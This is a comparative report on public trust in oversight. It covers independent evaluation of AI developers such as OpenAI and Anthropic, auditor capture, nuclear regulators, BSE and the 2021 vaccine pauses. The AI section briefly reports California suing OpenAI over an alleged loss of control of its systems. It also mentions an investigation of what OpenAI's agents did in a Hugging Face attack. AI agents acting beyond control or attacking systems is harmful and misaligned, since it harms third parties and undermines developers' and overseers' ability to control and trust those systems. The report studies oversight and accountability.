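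| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records | Two reports, subject to redactions, but not because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Selected models and OpenAI's own tests of their behaviour | Its findings, except those about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Some findings, though OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

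These are short projects. Apollo's team of six will stay for four months. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot, which OpenAI and Transluce hope to follow with about eight more weeks in early 2027.

Critics complained that this fell short of the access Altman had promised. In Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), a copy of a report by the American broadcaster NPR, the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx pointed out that no evaluator could read the company's internal messages and that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees. She thought these conversations mattered because employees can tell evaluators what the evaluations have missed. OpenAI replied that no standards for this kind of evaluation existed yet, that it expected to deepen its relationships with the evaluators,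 and that they could ask to speak to staff it had not already approved.

Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal. This matters because readers might not otherwise notice that information is missing.

### Who can stop a dangerous model

As Reuters and thezvi describe them, these agreements let evaluators inspect and publish, but not halt training or block a release. If METR concluded that one of Anthropic's models was too dangerous to sell, Anthropic could still sell it. The evaluators' influence would then depend on how customers, journalists and politicians reacted to the report. In Verasight's poll, 80% of Americans wanted the government to be able to block such a system.

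The White House accord of September 2026 did not add this power. Anthropic describes it as a pledge by companies to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that its new assessments also support its commitments under the accord. The accord is voluntary, so a company that breaks its promise can expect criticism but no penalty. A promise to hire an auditor also doesn't settle what the auditor can see or publish, so METR's access at Anthropic and Transluce's much narrower project at OpenAI could both count as keeping that promise.

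States can go further than a voluntary accord. Illinois has an audit law, and California has a registry of auditors. In principle, a law can require an audit even if the developer does not want one, and a registry can help the public tell qualified auditors from consultants paid to give favorable reviews. However, an audit can stop a dangerous model only if a regulator or court has the power to act on the findings.

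Courts can act without an audit, but usually only after something has gone wrong. ITPro reports that California has sued OpenAI over what the state's attorney general called a loss of control of its systems. A lawsuit can force a company to hand over documents it would never show a voluntary evaluator, but it begins with an accusation and may take years. It might deter carelessness without reassuring people about the next model.

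### Whether auditors stay independent

An auditor may depend so much on the company it inspects that it stops being a real check. Economists call this *capture*. It can happen even if everyone involved is honest, because an evaluator that needs a developer's permission to return next year has a reason to avoid upsetting that developer.

Reuters reports that experts doubt the independence of evaluators partly because Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them. In the earlier example, if careful developers choose strict auditors and careless ones choose lenient auditors, a resident who cannot tell the auditors apart should raise her trust only from 0.40 to 0.44 when a developer passes its audit. Careful developers gain little from choosing strict auditors, because careless ones can display a certificate that looks the same.

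Developers have also wanted influence over what evaluators say. When METR (2026) published its evaluation of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it stated at the top that OpenAI's communications and legal team had required review and approval of the post. Reuters reported in October that OpenAI and Anthropic had both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared losing trade secrets. It also reported that Anthropic had since become more open in negotiations.

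*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them. This is sensible when a report describes a security flaw that attackers could use. But the delay also lets the company announce the problem first and take credit for its candour. The disclosure would then look voluntary to the public, even though the company made it only because the evaluator was about to publish.

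Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that an investigation cannot be independent if OpenAI has the final say on much of what it covers. In many cases OpenAI can also approve each member of the evaluators' teams. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI and so has an interest in the dispute, but former employees have made similar criticisms. thezvi cites three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately during an outside safety collaboration. All three said the new arrangements would make it easy for the company to hide things. Their dismissal may also make other employees more cautious about what they tell evaluators.

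Some safeguards exist. Anthropic says its evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. OpenAI's published protocols cover conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods, which usually restrict how soon someone can move between an evaluator and the company it has evaluated. METR's note about GPT-5.6 Sol is also a safeguard, because METR used it to tell readers that OpenAI had controlled the text, so they could decide how far to discount the text.

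The best-known audit failure is that of Enron, an American energy company that collapsed in 2001 after its auditors had approved misleading accounts. O'Neill said commentators use the example lazily to suggest that every auditor is as untrustworthy as Enron's. She noted that many people want to reform financial audits but hardly anyone wants to abolish them. Likewise, a few captured AI evaluators would be a reason to change who appoints and pays evaluators, but not to let developers go unchecked.

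If government did the auditing, developers could no longer choose their own auditors. But a public regulator would still need companies to explain their systems, and it may recruit its staff from them. It can also depend on politicians who want the industry to grow. Using both private and public evaluators might be safer than relying on either. If each misses a dangerous fault 20% of the time, both will miss it only 4% of the time, provided their mistakes are unrelated. Their mistakes would be related if both relied on the same documents selected by the developer.

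Even an independent evaluator may lack the time to do the work properly. After the Hugging Face attack, two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated what OpenAI's agents had done. Mother Jones reports that they had six days on site in total and so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. They acknowledged that these agents had much worse judgement than human researchers, and one of the investigators, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing important details. O'Neill wanted accounts to go to people with enough time and experience to assess them, and these investigators had the experience but not enough time to read the evidence themselves.

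## Nuclear power: trust in operators and regulators before and after accidents

The United States and Japan have each abolished a nuclear regulator that critics considered too close to the industry it inspected, and each has had a serious accident during which the public received wrong or contradictory information. If lost trust can return, the history of nuclear power should show when and why. Pollsters have asked Americans about nuclear power since the 1950s, but they have usually asked whether people want it and only occasionally whether they trust those in charge. The long poll series therefore measure acceptance, and most evidence about trust comes from single surveys taken soon after something went wrong.

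### The Atomic Energy Commission and its break-up

In 1954, Congress told the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both to promote nuclear power and to protect the public from its dangers (Walker, 1992, *Containing the Atom*). Most Americans were not worried about nuclear plants at first. In a February 1956 poll, 69% said they had no fear of one in their community (Walker, 2004, *Three Mile Island*).

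In January 1972, the AEC opened hearings on emergency core-cooling systems, which pump water into a reactor that has lost its normal coolant. The hearings brought the AEC's judgement under close public examination. Ford and Kendall (1974) report that the AEC filled the hearing board with its own employees. The participants included the AEC's regulatory staff, reactor manufacturers, electricity companies and an alliance of sixty citizens' groups. Ford and Kendall's organisation advised the alliance.

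The hearings revealed that many of the AEC's own experts disagreed with it. *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission* quotes Ford's August 1972 testimony that he had been surprised by how many people at two government nuclear sites held views quite different from the official position. The AEC had not announced this disagreement, so the public learned of it from critics. The hearings lasted until July 1973 and led to new requirements for cooling systems.

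But they cannot have caused the original loss of confidence. In October 1971 the Washington Post had already written that public confidence in the AEC's enforcement of safety standards was "at a low ebb", though this was the newspaper's opinion, not a poll result. James Schlesinger, who had become the AEC's chairman that August, promised that it would act as a referee and stop fighting the industry's battles, and he greatly enlarged the regulatory staff. According to Walker, these changes won praise from many people but did not restore confidence.

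Congress then separated the two jobs. President Ford signed the law on 11 October 1974, and the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began work on 19 January 1975 (Wellock and Boyle, *Atomic Fission*, 2025). Another agency took over energy research and development, and later became part of the Department of Energy. In its own short history, the NRC acknowledges that the AEC's competing duties had undermined public confidence in the AEC's safety programme.

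The new regulator, the NRC, had about 2,000 staff, nearly all from the old one. Critics of nuclear power withheld judgement for several months, but turned against the NRC after it responded to industry complaints by speeding up a review of plutonium fuel. In January 1976 an NRC engineer, Robert Pollard, resigned and said in an interview for *60 Minutes*, a television programme with about 23 million viewers a week, that his superiors had discouraged him from raising safety concerns. The NRC investigated his complaint itself, which gave people who suspected it of protecting the industry little reason to believe its conclusion that it was not suppressing its experts' views.

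Most Americans still supported nuclear power during this period. Walker reports that in an August 1975 Harris poll, 63% favoured expanding it and 19% were opposed. In June 1976, 71% told Gallup it was important to build more plants, but 40% also wanted existing plants to cut back until safety rules became stricter. Many people evidently wanted the electricity but doubted that the existing rules made it safe enough.

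### Three Mile Island

The accident at Three Mile Island began early on 28 March 1979. The plant's operator, Metropolitan Edison, at first told the public much less than people needed to know. On the second day, an inspector from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) said the danger was over for people outside the plant. On the third day, Pennsylvania's governor, Richard Thornburgh, advised pregnant women and young children nearby to leave. On the fourth day, the NRC's chairman, Joseph Hendrie, discussed a hydrogen bubble in the reactor and the possibility of a wider evacuation.

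Some of the false reassurance came from ignorance. Large parts of the reactor core had melted early in the accident, but Walker notes that people still did not know this seven months later, when a presidential commission reported. Other information came out only because the NRC had taped its closed meetings. Congressional staff gave the transcripts to reporters, who published Hendrie's remark that he and the governor were like "blind men staggering around making decisions". Many readers concluded that the NRC had tried to play down the danger. Walker, who worked as the NRC's historian, thinks this conclusion misrepresents officials who were trying to be truthful without spreading rumours.

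In surveys, people judged the company and the government very differently. The national figures in the table come from Resources' *Public Opinion and Nuclear Power Before and After Three Mile Island*, a review of more than forty polls, and the local figures come from Walker.

| What people judged | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The government's handling of the accident | 375 people living within 15 miles, 2–8 April | 69% approved, 21% disapproved |
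| The NRC's performance | A national sample, soon after the accident | 44% positive, 41% negative |
| Information from the NRC | 1,500 households, July and August | 57% found it useful or extremely useful |
| Information from Met Ed | The same households | 11% found it useful or extremely useful, 60% totally useless |

In national polls, majorities also accused Met Ed of concealing the danger. The NRC probably benefited from sending Harold Denton, a senior engineer, to the plant, where he briefed reporters and made a good impression on local people. But Met Ed was also running the reactor when it failed, so its low ratings may reflect blame for the accident as well as anger about its statements. The goodwill towards the NRC did not last, and Walker describes growing local anger at both the company and the regulator during the clean-up. *Nuclear reactions*, a journal article on public attitudes,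 concluded that trust in the nuclear industry fell to its lowest level ever after the accident.

Public acceptance of nuclear power fell sharply and then partly recovered. Harris repeatedly asked whether people "favor or oppose the building of more nuclear power plants in the United States". The table shows the percentage in favour minus the percentage against, as reported by Resources.

| Date | Lead for supporters | Circumstances |
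|---|---|---|
| October 1978 | 26 points | Before the accident |
| Shortly after the accident | 1 point | Heavy news coverage |
| August 1979 | 19 points | The accident had left the headlines, with no apparent harm to health |
| October and November 1979 | Opponents led twice | The presidential commission published its report |
| January 1980 | 12 points | About nine months after the accident |

A series of polls by The New York Times and CBS seems to show a larger fall. They asked, "Would you approve or disapprove of building more nuclear power plants?" In July 1977, 69% approved and 21% disapproved, but on 5 April 1979 only 46% approved and 41% disapproved. The polls were nearly two years apart, so part of the fall may have happened before the accident. Opposition to local plants rose from 33% to 56% between the same two polls, and part of that rise certainly seems to have come before the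 accident, because Harris had already found 56% opposed to a plant in their community in October 1978.

People's beliefs about safety changed even less. In Harris polls, 64% of people said nuclear plants were "very safe" or "somewhat safe" in October 1978, and 67% said so a week after the accident. According to HuffPost's *Energy Solution or Accident Waiting to Happen*, 42% of people in another poll said the accident made them less inclined to support nuclear power, and just as many said it had not affected their opinion.

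### The Kemeny Commission

President Carter appointed a twelve-member commission, led by the mathematician John Kemeny, to investigate the accident. The White House deliberately left out anyone with strong views for or against nuclear power. According to Walker, the commission's main finding, published at the end of October 1979, was that people had failed more than equipment. Operators had too little training and no clear sign in the control room that a crucial valve was stuck open. A similar fault had occurred in 1977 at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where an operator stopped the leak in time. Neither the reactor's manufacturer nor the NRC passed on a warning that could have prevented the accident at Three Mile Island.

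The commission concluded that the NRC, as it was then organised, could not ensure an acceptable level of safety. It also reported that the radiation released would have a negligible effect on people's physical health. Critics complained that the commission did not recommend halting construction of new plants.

Support fell that autumn without a new accident, after independent investigators reported serious faults in the company, the manufacturer and the regulator. If the report caused the fall, candid bad news reduced acceptance, but support had mostly recovered by January. Fears about oil supplies may have caused the recovery, because they grew after Iranian students took American diplomats hostage on 4 November. Harris asked about building plants, not trust in the NRC, so its figures cannot show whether the report made people trust the NRC less for its failures or more for submitting to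 an investigation.

### Two decades without another American accident

The recovery in support for new plants did not last. A Harris poll cited in Flynn's *Public Trust and the Future of Nuclear Power* found 30% of Americans in favour and 61% opposed in 1988, almost the reverse of 1975. Physics and Society (2001) attributes much of the change to Chernobyl, which turned an ambivalent public into a hostile one. Flynn noted in 1992 that American reactors had run for hundreds of reactor-years since Three Mile Island without a comparable failure, but the public still saw the accident as evidence of serious risk.

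He considered distrust of government and industry the main obstacle to new plants. Some of this distrust came from outside the civilian power industry, so running a civilian station well could do little to reduce it. Slovic, Flynn and Layman (1991), in *Perceived risk, trust, and the politics of nuclear waste*, argued that the mishandling of waste at military weapons sites had created a deep distrust that nobody could remove quickly. This distrust was obstructing the Department of Energy's plans for storing nuclear waste.

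Support for nuclear power did not recover even when most people thought plants had become safer. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Is Increasingly Ambivalent Toward Nuclear Power, Poll Says* describes a 1999 Associated Press poll in which 60% of adults thought so. Support was 45%, ten points lower than in 1989, and half of the respondents still expected a serious accident at an American plant. Cheap energy from other sources may have given people less reason to want nuclear power.

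### Tepco's false records and Fukushima

In Japan, the most damaging disclosures before 2011 concerned records rather than an accident. During the late 1980s and the 1990s, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (Tepco) concealed cracks and falsified inspection records at its nuclear plants. An engineer who had inspected its reactors for the American company General Electric warned the Japanese government in a letter in July 2000. Officials revealed his identity to Tepco, and the public did not learn of the falsification until 29 August 2002.

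Tepco's president and chairman resigned, and by April 2003 the company had shut down all seventeen of its reactors for checks. It promised to become more open, but in 2007 it admitted many more falsifications it had not reported in 2002. The 2002 scandal also damaged the regulator, which had been slow to act and belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. Congress had broken up the AEC in 1974 to remove the same conflict of interest.

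Acceptance of nuclear power nevertheless remained high. In a 2009 Japanese government survey, about 60% of respondents wanted to promote it. They may have forgiven Tepco, or they may have still distrusted it but thought Japan needed nuclear power because it imports most of its fuel.

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami disabled the cooling systems at Tepco's Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three reactor cores melted. Tepco did not publicly confirm the meltdowns until May. In 2016 an investigation found that Tepco's president had told staff not to use the word "meltdown", and the company apologised for a cover-up. Tepco had also calculated in 2008 that a tsunami more than 15 metres high could strike the plant, but did not tell the regulator until four days before the accident.

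A commission appointed by Japan's parliament concluded in July 2012 that the Fukushima disaster was man-made and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and Tepco. That September, Japan replaced its nuclear regulator with the Nuclear Regulation Authority, which was independent of the ministry that promoted nuclear power.

Opposition to nuclear power grew for at least a year after the Fukushima accident. In Pew Research Center surveys, 44% of Japanese people wanted to reduce the country's reliance on nuclear power in the spring of 2011, and 70% did a year later. Both surveys followed the accident, so its immediate shock cannot explain the increase. By the second survey, people had learned more about Tepco's conduct, but they had also seen the evacuation continue and most of the country's reactors close without a nationwide collapse of the electricity supply.

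In February 2023, after energy prices soared, a poll by the newspaper Asahi Shimbun found that 51% of people favoured restarting idle reactors and 42% opposed it. Trust in Tepco had not recovered to the same extent. The new regulator barred the company from operating its large Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant from 2021 to 2023 because of security failures. In an October 2025 survey by the surrounding prefecture, Niigata, nearly 70% of residents were worried about Tepco running the plant. The prefecture agreed to a restart anyway, and Tepco started one of the reactors early in 2026. The two surveys covered different populations, but together they suggest that a country can return to nuclear power while many people living near a plant still distrust its operator.

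### Why American support has risen

American support for nuclear energy has also risen. Gallup's *Nuclear Energy Support Near Record High in U.S* describes responses to a survey question, first asked in 1994, about whether people favour nuclear energy as one of the ways to provide electricity. The 2019 and 2023 results come from earlier Gallup reports.

| Year | Result |
|---|---|
| 1994 | 57% in favour, 37% opposed |
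| 2001 | Evenly divided |
| 2010 | 62% in favour, the highest result |
| 2016 | A majority opposed, for the only time |
| 2019 | 49% in favour, 49% opposed |
| 2023 | 55% in favour, 44% opposed |
| 2025 | 61% in favour, 35% opposed |

Supporters of nuclear energy continued to outnumber opponents in this series until 2015, so the Fukushima accident does not stand out. A majority opposed nuclear energy in 2016, five years after the accident, when petrol was cheap.

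*Public Opinion 2026* (2026), by the polling company Bisconti Research, reports an even higher figure for May 2026, with 77% in favour and 23% opposed. Its question, about "the use of nuclear energy as one of the ways to provide electricity", is very similar to Gallup's. Bisconti specialises in nuclear communications, and its two figures add up to 100%, with no share for people without an opinion. The American Nuclear Society's *Recent surveys confirm high levels of U.S. nuclear support* (2025) acknowledges that such surveys' results sometimes differ widely. Much of the 16-point difference between Gallup's 2025 figure and Bisconti's figure fourteen months later probably comes from the methods.

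Concern about energy explains the rise in support for nuclear energy better than restored trust does. Gallup observed in 2023 that Americans had generally been more open to it when oil was expensive. In its 2025 report, Gallup suggested that recent inflation might have contributed to the rise, and noted that technology companies wanted nuclear power for their data centres. Republicans' support had grown by 12 points since 2023 and independents' by 8, a difference that better conduct by plant operators would not obviously explain.

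Concern about climate change probably persuaded some people but does not explain the overall pattern well. In 2025, 92% of Democrats preferred alternative energy such as wind and solar to fossil fuels, but only 46% favoured nuclear energy, compared with 74% of Republicans. The share of all Americans who preferred alternative energy was also the lowest since Gallup began asking in 2011.

Support for building nuclear plants locally has grown too. When Gallup (2026) asked about "the construction of a nuclear energy plant in your area", 45% were in favour and 53% opposed, compared with 34% in favour in 2001. Someone who just wanted cheaper electricity could prefer a plant built elsewhere, so this increase suggests that people have become less afraid of nuclear power or trust its operators more.

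Opinion may also have recovered because younger people have replaced those who remember the accidents. In the 2026 survey, 50% of adults under 35 would accept a local plant, compared with 39% of those aged 55 or over. If this is the reason, opinion can recover without anyone who lost trust in 1979 regaining it. A single survey cannot confirm this, because younger people may differ from older ones for other reasons.

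The best recent evidence about operators is Bisconti's finding that 58% of Americans had a favourable impression of their nearest nuclear plants and how they had operated recently. Another 22% had an unfavourable impression and 21% had none. A favourable impression is closer to satisfaction with past performance than to trust that a company would admit a dangerous fault. These figures also don't measure trust in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

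### France and the United States

Slovic's comparison of France and the United States suggests that people can accept a technology they fear. The French and Americans were equally afraid of nuclear power, yet France built enough reactors to supply most of its electricity. The French trusted experts more than Americans did and were more willing to leave decisions to them and to the government.

French reactions to Three Mile Island fit this account. Resources' *The Accident Heard Around the World* found that opposition to nuclear power rose considerably in Canada and Sweden, but if anything fell in France. Yet in the same French poll, 76% regarded the accident as serious or catastrophic, and only 13% agreed that France was immune from a similar one.

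However, opposition also barely changed in Japan and West Germany, so French trust in engineers was not necessary for such a mild response. French people also saw a greater need for nuclear power and expected more economic benefit from it, which could make them accept it whether or not they trusted the state. The programme's success may also have created some of the trust, since people who depend on reactors every day have a reason to believe the managers are competent.

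### Which views the record supports

The AEC's experience partly supports the argument for outside control. Schlesinger's reforms failed to restore confidence while the AEC still promoted the industry, but giving regulation to a separate agency, the NRC, did not satisfy the critics either. The NRC had kept most of the old staff, so people could reasonably doubt how much had changed. Japan's new regulator went further by stopping Tepco from operating a plant, but this also reminded the public of Tepco's failings.

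Three Mile Island gives some support to the argument for openness, because people rated Met Ed's information much lower than the NRC's during the same accident. The later lack of enthusiasm for new plants fits Slovic's argument that years of safe operation build little trust, but the quick recovery after the Kemeny report fits it less well.

Tepco's case is stronger evidence that concealment destroys trust, because residents still distrusted the company after national support for nuclear power rose and the regulator changed. But Tepco also operated the reactors that melted down, so residents might distrust it almost as much even if it had disclosed everything promptly. Its falsified records also revealed poor safety practices, which gave even people who cared only about competence a reason to think less of it.

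France is the best evidence for the view that existing trust shapes how people react to bad news, but the country's need for energy may explain the public's calm just as well.

To separate these causes, researchers would need to have asked the same people about the operator, the regulator and nuclear power itself after the accident, after the disclosure of what had gone wrong, and after the reform. In Japan, the accident, the main revelations about it and the new regulator all came within eighteen months, while nearly every reactor in the country shut down. The public's reaction to any one of these events is therefore mixed with its reaction to the others.

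## Food scares and vaccines: what early and late warnings did to trust

A government that suspects a danger before anyone can prove it has to decide when to tell the public. An early warning may lead people to give up something harmless or even useful, while a delay may leave them using something dangerous. British ministers waited to warn the public about BSE (mad cow disease), a fatal brain disease of cattle. In 2021, American and European health authorities gave early warnings when a few people developed unusual blood clots after a COVID-19 vaccine. Supporters of early warnings concede that people become less willing to use a product at first, but expect greater trust to make up for this later.

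### Ten years of reassurance about beef

Government vets identified BSE in November 1986. Cattle caught it from feed that contained the remains of other cattle, and nobody knew whether people could catch it from beef. In February 1989, scientists led by Sir Richard Southwood advised the government that the risk to people was remote, but warned that the consequences would be extremely serious if they were wrong. Ministers repeated the reassurance much more often than the warning. In May 1990, after a pet cat had died of a similar disease, the agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered his four-year-old daughter a beefburger in front of television cameras.

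The government banned the suspect cattle feed in 1988, and in 1989 it banned the sale of potentially infected offal, including brain and spinal cord, for human food. But inspectors later found that some slaughterhouses had not removed all of this offal. On 20 March 1996 the health secretary, Stephen Dorrell, told Parliament that ten people had developed a new form of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a fatal brain disease, and that the most likely cause was exposure to BSE before the offal ban.

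The Phillips Inquiry, which the next government set up, reported in October 2000 that ministers had not lied about BSE. They had believed the risk was remote and worried that the public would overreact, so they set out to calm people instead of explaining what scientists did not know. The inquiry judged this campaign of reassurance a mistake that had left the public feeling betrayed in 1996. It also found that officials had restricted information about the disease in the first half of 1987.

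BSE is therefore a less clear case of concealment than the toxic leak in White and Eiser's experiment, where the managers knew they had been wrong. For most of the period, ministers' main fault was presenting an uncertain judgement as firm. Batteux and colleagues found that when conflicting evidence appeared, people who had read a confident announcement about vaccines lost more trust than people who had read about the uncertainties. British consumers had heard confident announcements about beef for years before the deaths of young people contradicted them.

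Misplaced reassurance also makes later reassurance less useful. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one food scare in ten involves a real danger. A cautious government warns the public in 80% of the real cases and 10% of the harmless ones. A complacent government warns the public in only 10% of the real cases and none of the harmless ones. Bayes' rule then gives the chance that the food is dangerous after a warning or a reassurance from each government.

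| Government | Chance of danger after it says the food is safe | Chance of danger after it issues a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 2% | 47% |
| Complacent | 9% | 100% |

More than half of the cautious government's warnings are false alarms, and people who know this may ignore some of them. But its assurances reduce the apparent danger from 10% to about 2%, while the complacent government's assurances hardly change it. After March 1996 the British public had good reason to think their government was complacent, so its statements about other foods could reassure them less. A government that sometimes issues warnings is more believable when it says something is safe, and this is the best argument for expecting the benefits of an early warning to outweigh its harms.

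It is hard to say how much trust BSE destroyed. When a member of Parliament asked in 2002 for survey figures on confidence in food safety for each year since 1997–98, the minister replied with results from the Food Standards Agency's annual survey, which had begun only in 2000 (Hansard, 2002). Without a comparable survey from before the announcement, the later figures can show whether trust was rising, but not whether it had returned to its old level.

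### A food regulator that meets in public

The Food Standards Agency opened in April 2000 and took over food safety from the agriculture ministry. The ministry had to protect both consumers and farmers' incomes, much as the US Atomic Energy Commission had both promoted and regulated nuclear power. When the Phillips Inquiry reported that October, the new agency blamed secrecy and a reluctance to trust the public, and promised that "never again will vital information on food safety risks be withheld", according to the trade publication Just Food.

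According to the National Audit Office (2003), which examines British public spending, the Food Standards Agency held its board meetings in public and regularly consulted consumer groups. In 2001–02 it investigated 506 possible food safety incidents and issued 47 Food Hazard Warnings, nearly one a week. These warnings told local authorities about possible dangers or required them to remove food from sale. In 2002, 60% of the public were very or fairly confident in the agency's role. This is only weak evidence that the public tolerates frequent alarms, because most people probably never heard of most of the warnings.

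Fears about particular foods declined in the agency's early years. FeedNavigator's *Is food safety less of a worry now?* (2003) reports that concern about BSE fell from 61% in 2000 to 45% in 2002. Concern about pesticides also fell, from 50% to 44% in a single year. The agency's chairman, Sir John Krebs, said it had made "some headway in the journey to earning public confidence and trust". The drop in concern about BSE may reflect growing trust, but the disease was also becoming rarer in cattle, so people could have worried less about beef without thinking any better of its regulators.

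The agency's record of trust in itself looks much less orderly, because it kept changing what it asked and whom.

| Survey | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Annual survey, October 2000 | Positive view of the new agency | 52% |
| Annual survey, published February 2002 | Trust, among people who had heard of the agency | About 80% |
| Annual survey, 2002 | Confidence in the agency's role | 60% |
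| Quarterly tracker, September 2008 | Trust, among people who had heard of the agency | 50% |
| Quarterly tracker, December 2009 | Trust / confidence | 44% / 62% |
| Quarterly tracker, March 2010 | Trust / confidence | 50% / 63% |

The 52% figure comes from Just Food and the 80% figure from Hansard. Together with the later figures, they may not show a real rapid rise and collapse in trust in the agency. Atkinson (2010), in *Quarterly public attitudes tracker*, warned against comparing trust in the two surveys because the order of the questions and how respondents were chosen had changed. She also thought the fall to 44% and the return to 50% probably came from the wording, order and answer scale of the questions. Confidence in the agency changed by only one point between the same two surveys, although general concern about food safety dropped from 70% to 59%.

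The agency hired consultants to find out why fewer people seemed to trust it than to have confidence in it. Bryson and Purdon (2010), in *Quarterly Public Attitudes Tracker*, suggested that the answer scales explained the gap. People described their confidence in words, from "very confident" to "not at all confident", but rated their trust from 1 to 7. Only the ends of the trust scale had labels, and the top label meant complete trust. Someone who was fairly happy with the agency therefore had an obvious answer to the confidence question but not to the trust question.

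Bryson and Purdon also suspected that people associated "confidence" with protection from dangers such as BSE, and "trust" with how the agency was run. If so, a regulator could be good at catching contaminated food and still score poorly on trust because people disliked its politics or its advice about salt. They recommended testing how people understood the questions, which nobody had done.

On the most cautious reading of these figures, confidence in the agency was about 60% both soon after it opened and eight years later. Public meetings evidently did not make trust grow year after year. They may have stopped it from falling, or made no difference because few people watch a food regulator's board meetings. Britain had no second food agency that met in private, so it is impossible to separate the effects of openness, independence and the end of the BSE epidemic using these surveys.

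The record remained hard to follow because the Food Standards Agency completely redesigned the tracker after the 2010 review. In July 2020 the agency started another survey, Food and You 2, and it says the results cannot be compared with the older ones.

The new survey did record a fall in trust without a food scare. The Food Standards Agency's *Understanding Consumer Trust in the FSA and Food System*, written with the polling company Ipsos, describes a decline between late 2022 and mid-2023, when trust in British government was falling generally. It cites research by the National Centre for Social Research on the damage to trust in government after people in Downing Street were found to have broken the government's own pandemic rules. The agency had no part in the rule-breaking, but it seems to have lost trust along with the rest of government. Being a separate regulator evidently did not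 protect it from public blame for what ministers do.

Confidence in food itself stayed high. In results published by the Food Standards Agency, 92% of people were confident in 2020 that their food was safe to eat, and 93% were at the end of 2022. According to the report with Ipsos, trust and acceptance can differ here because people have to eat and cannot check what is in their food, so they have little choice but to rely on the system. The report also distinguishes low trust, which seldom changes what people buy, from active distrust, which changes it more often because it is a specific suspicion.

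### Genetically modified food

Many British people developed this kind of specific suspicion about genetically modified (GM) food, which is made from crops whose genes scientists have altered in a laboratory. By 1999, British supermarkets were removing GM ingredients and European governments had stopped approving new GM crops, although nobody had shown that eating GM food harmed people. The timing suggests that the late warning about BSE contributed to the suspicion, because officials said there was no evidence of harm from GM food only a few years after saying much the same about beef. It can only be part of the explanation, since campaigners also objected to GM crops because of their effects on wildlife and the power they gave to seed companies.

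In Britain, the share of people concerned about GM food in the Food Standards Agency's annual survey fell from 43% in 2000 to 36% in 2002, according to FeedNavigator. Organic Research Centre's *Self congratulations from FSA* reports a further fall from 25% in 2006 to 20% in the eighth survey. The centre opposes GM farming and thought the survey self-congratulatory, so it had no reason to exaggerate the fall. But GM ingredients had also largely disappeared from British shops, and people may have stopped worrying because they no longer expected to eat them. Poortinga and Pidgeon found that in the middle of this period, most British people with an opinion still opposed GM food.

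Commentators often say that Americans lost faith in GM food as well, but one article that describes such a decline compares actual Pew Research Center results from two different questions. The article, on distrust of AI in IPS Journal, says that the share of Americans who thought GM food safe fell to 37% by 2014 and to 27% by 2020, although about 88% of scientists in one survey thought it safe. In 2014 Pew asked whether GM foods were generally safe or unsafe to eat. In the later survey people could also answer that they did not know enough to say, and about a third did.

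| Answer | 2014 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Generally safe | 37% | 27% |
| Generally unsafe | 57% | 38% |
| Don't know enough to say | Not offered | 33% |

The share who called GM food unsafe fell by 19 points, nearly twice as much as the share who called it safe. Among people who chose one or the other, 39% said "safe" in 2014 and 42% in 2020. The two surveys are therefore not good evidence that Americans became more worried about GM food in those six years. Many people who picked a side in 2014 might have preferred to say they had no view, which is a reason to doubt that either group held its opinion firmly.

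### The vaccine pauses of 2021

In March 2021 doctors in several European countries reported a rare combination of blood clots and low platelet counts in people who had recently had the AstraZeneca vaccine. Denmark suspended the vaccine on 11 March, and Germany, France, Italy and Spain followed within days. The EU's regulator, the European Medicines Agency, announced on 18 March that the benefits still outweighed the risks, and most countries started using it again.

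A month later the United States had the same problem with the Johnson & Johnson vaccine, which uses similar technology. On 13 April the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the CDC recommended a pause after six cases among nearly seven million doses. They wanted time to look for more cases and to warn doctors that heparin, the usual treatment for clots, could make these ones worse. When the pause ended on 23 April, they had confirmed 15 cases in about eight million doses, or roughly two per million.

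The pause was close to an ideal example for someone who thinks early warnings do too much harm. The danger was real but extremely rare, COVID-19 was killing hundreds of Americans a day, and the pause was front-page news everywhere. Trust in the two vaccines fell quickly and sharply. YouGov asked people before and after the news whether each vaccine was safe.

| Country and vaccine | Thought it safe before | Thought it safe after |
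|---|---|---|
| United States, Johnson & Johnson | 52% | 37% |
| Spain, AstraZeneca | 59% | 38% |
| Italy, AstraZeneca | 54% | 36% |
| Britain, AstraZeneca | 81% | 77% |

People in Britain had also heard about the clots, but the country kept using the vaccine in March. This could mean that the pause frightened people more than the clots did. A regulator that stops a vaccine shows that it takes the danger seriously, and most people will remember that more easily than a rate per million. But the British had other reasons to think well of AstraZeneca. Oxford University had helped develop the vaccine, and millions of people, including many respondents' parents, had already received it. In France, only about a third of people thought the vaccine was safe even before the suspension.

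Confidence in vaccines as a whole held up much better. YouGov found little sign that doubts about AstraZeneca had spread to the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines, which use a different technology. In Denmark, which stopped using AstraZeneca altogether in April, the political scientist Kim Sønderskov and his colleagues found that people were still as willing to have a COVID-19 vaccine as before the suspension. Danes could switch to another vaccine, an option that a country dependent on AstraZeneca would not have had. Their trust in the health authorities was also already unusually high.

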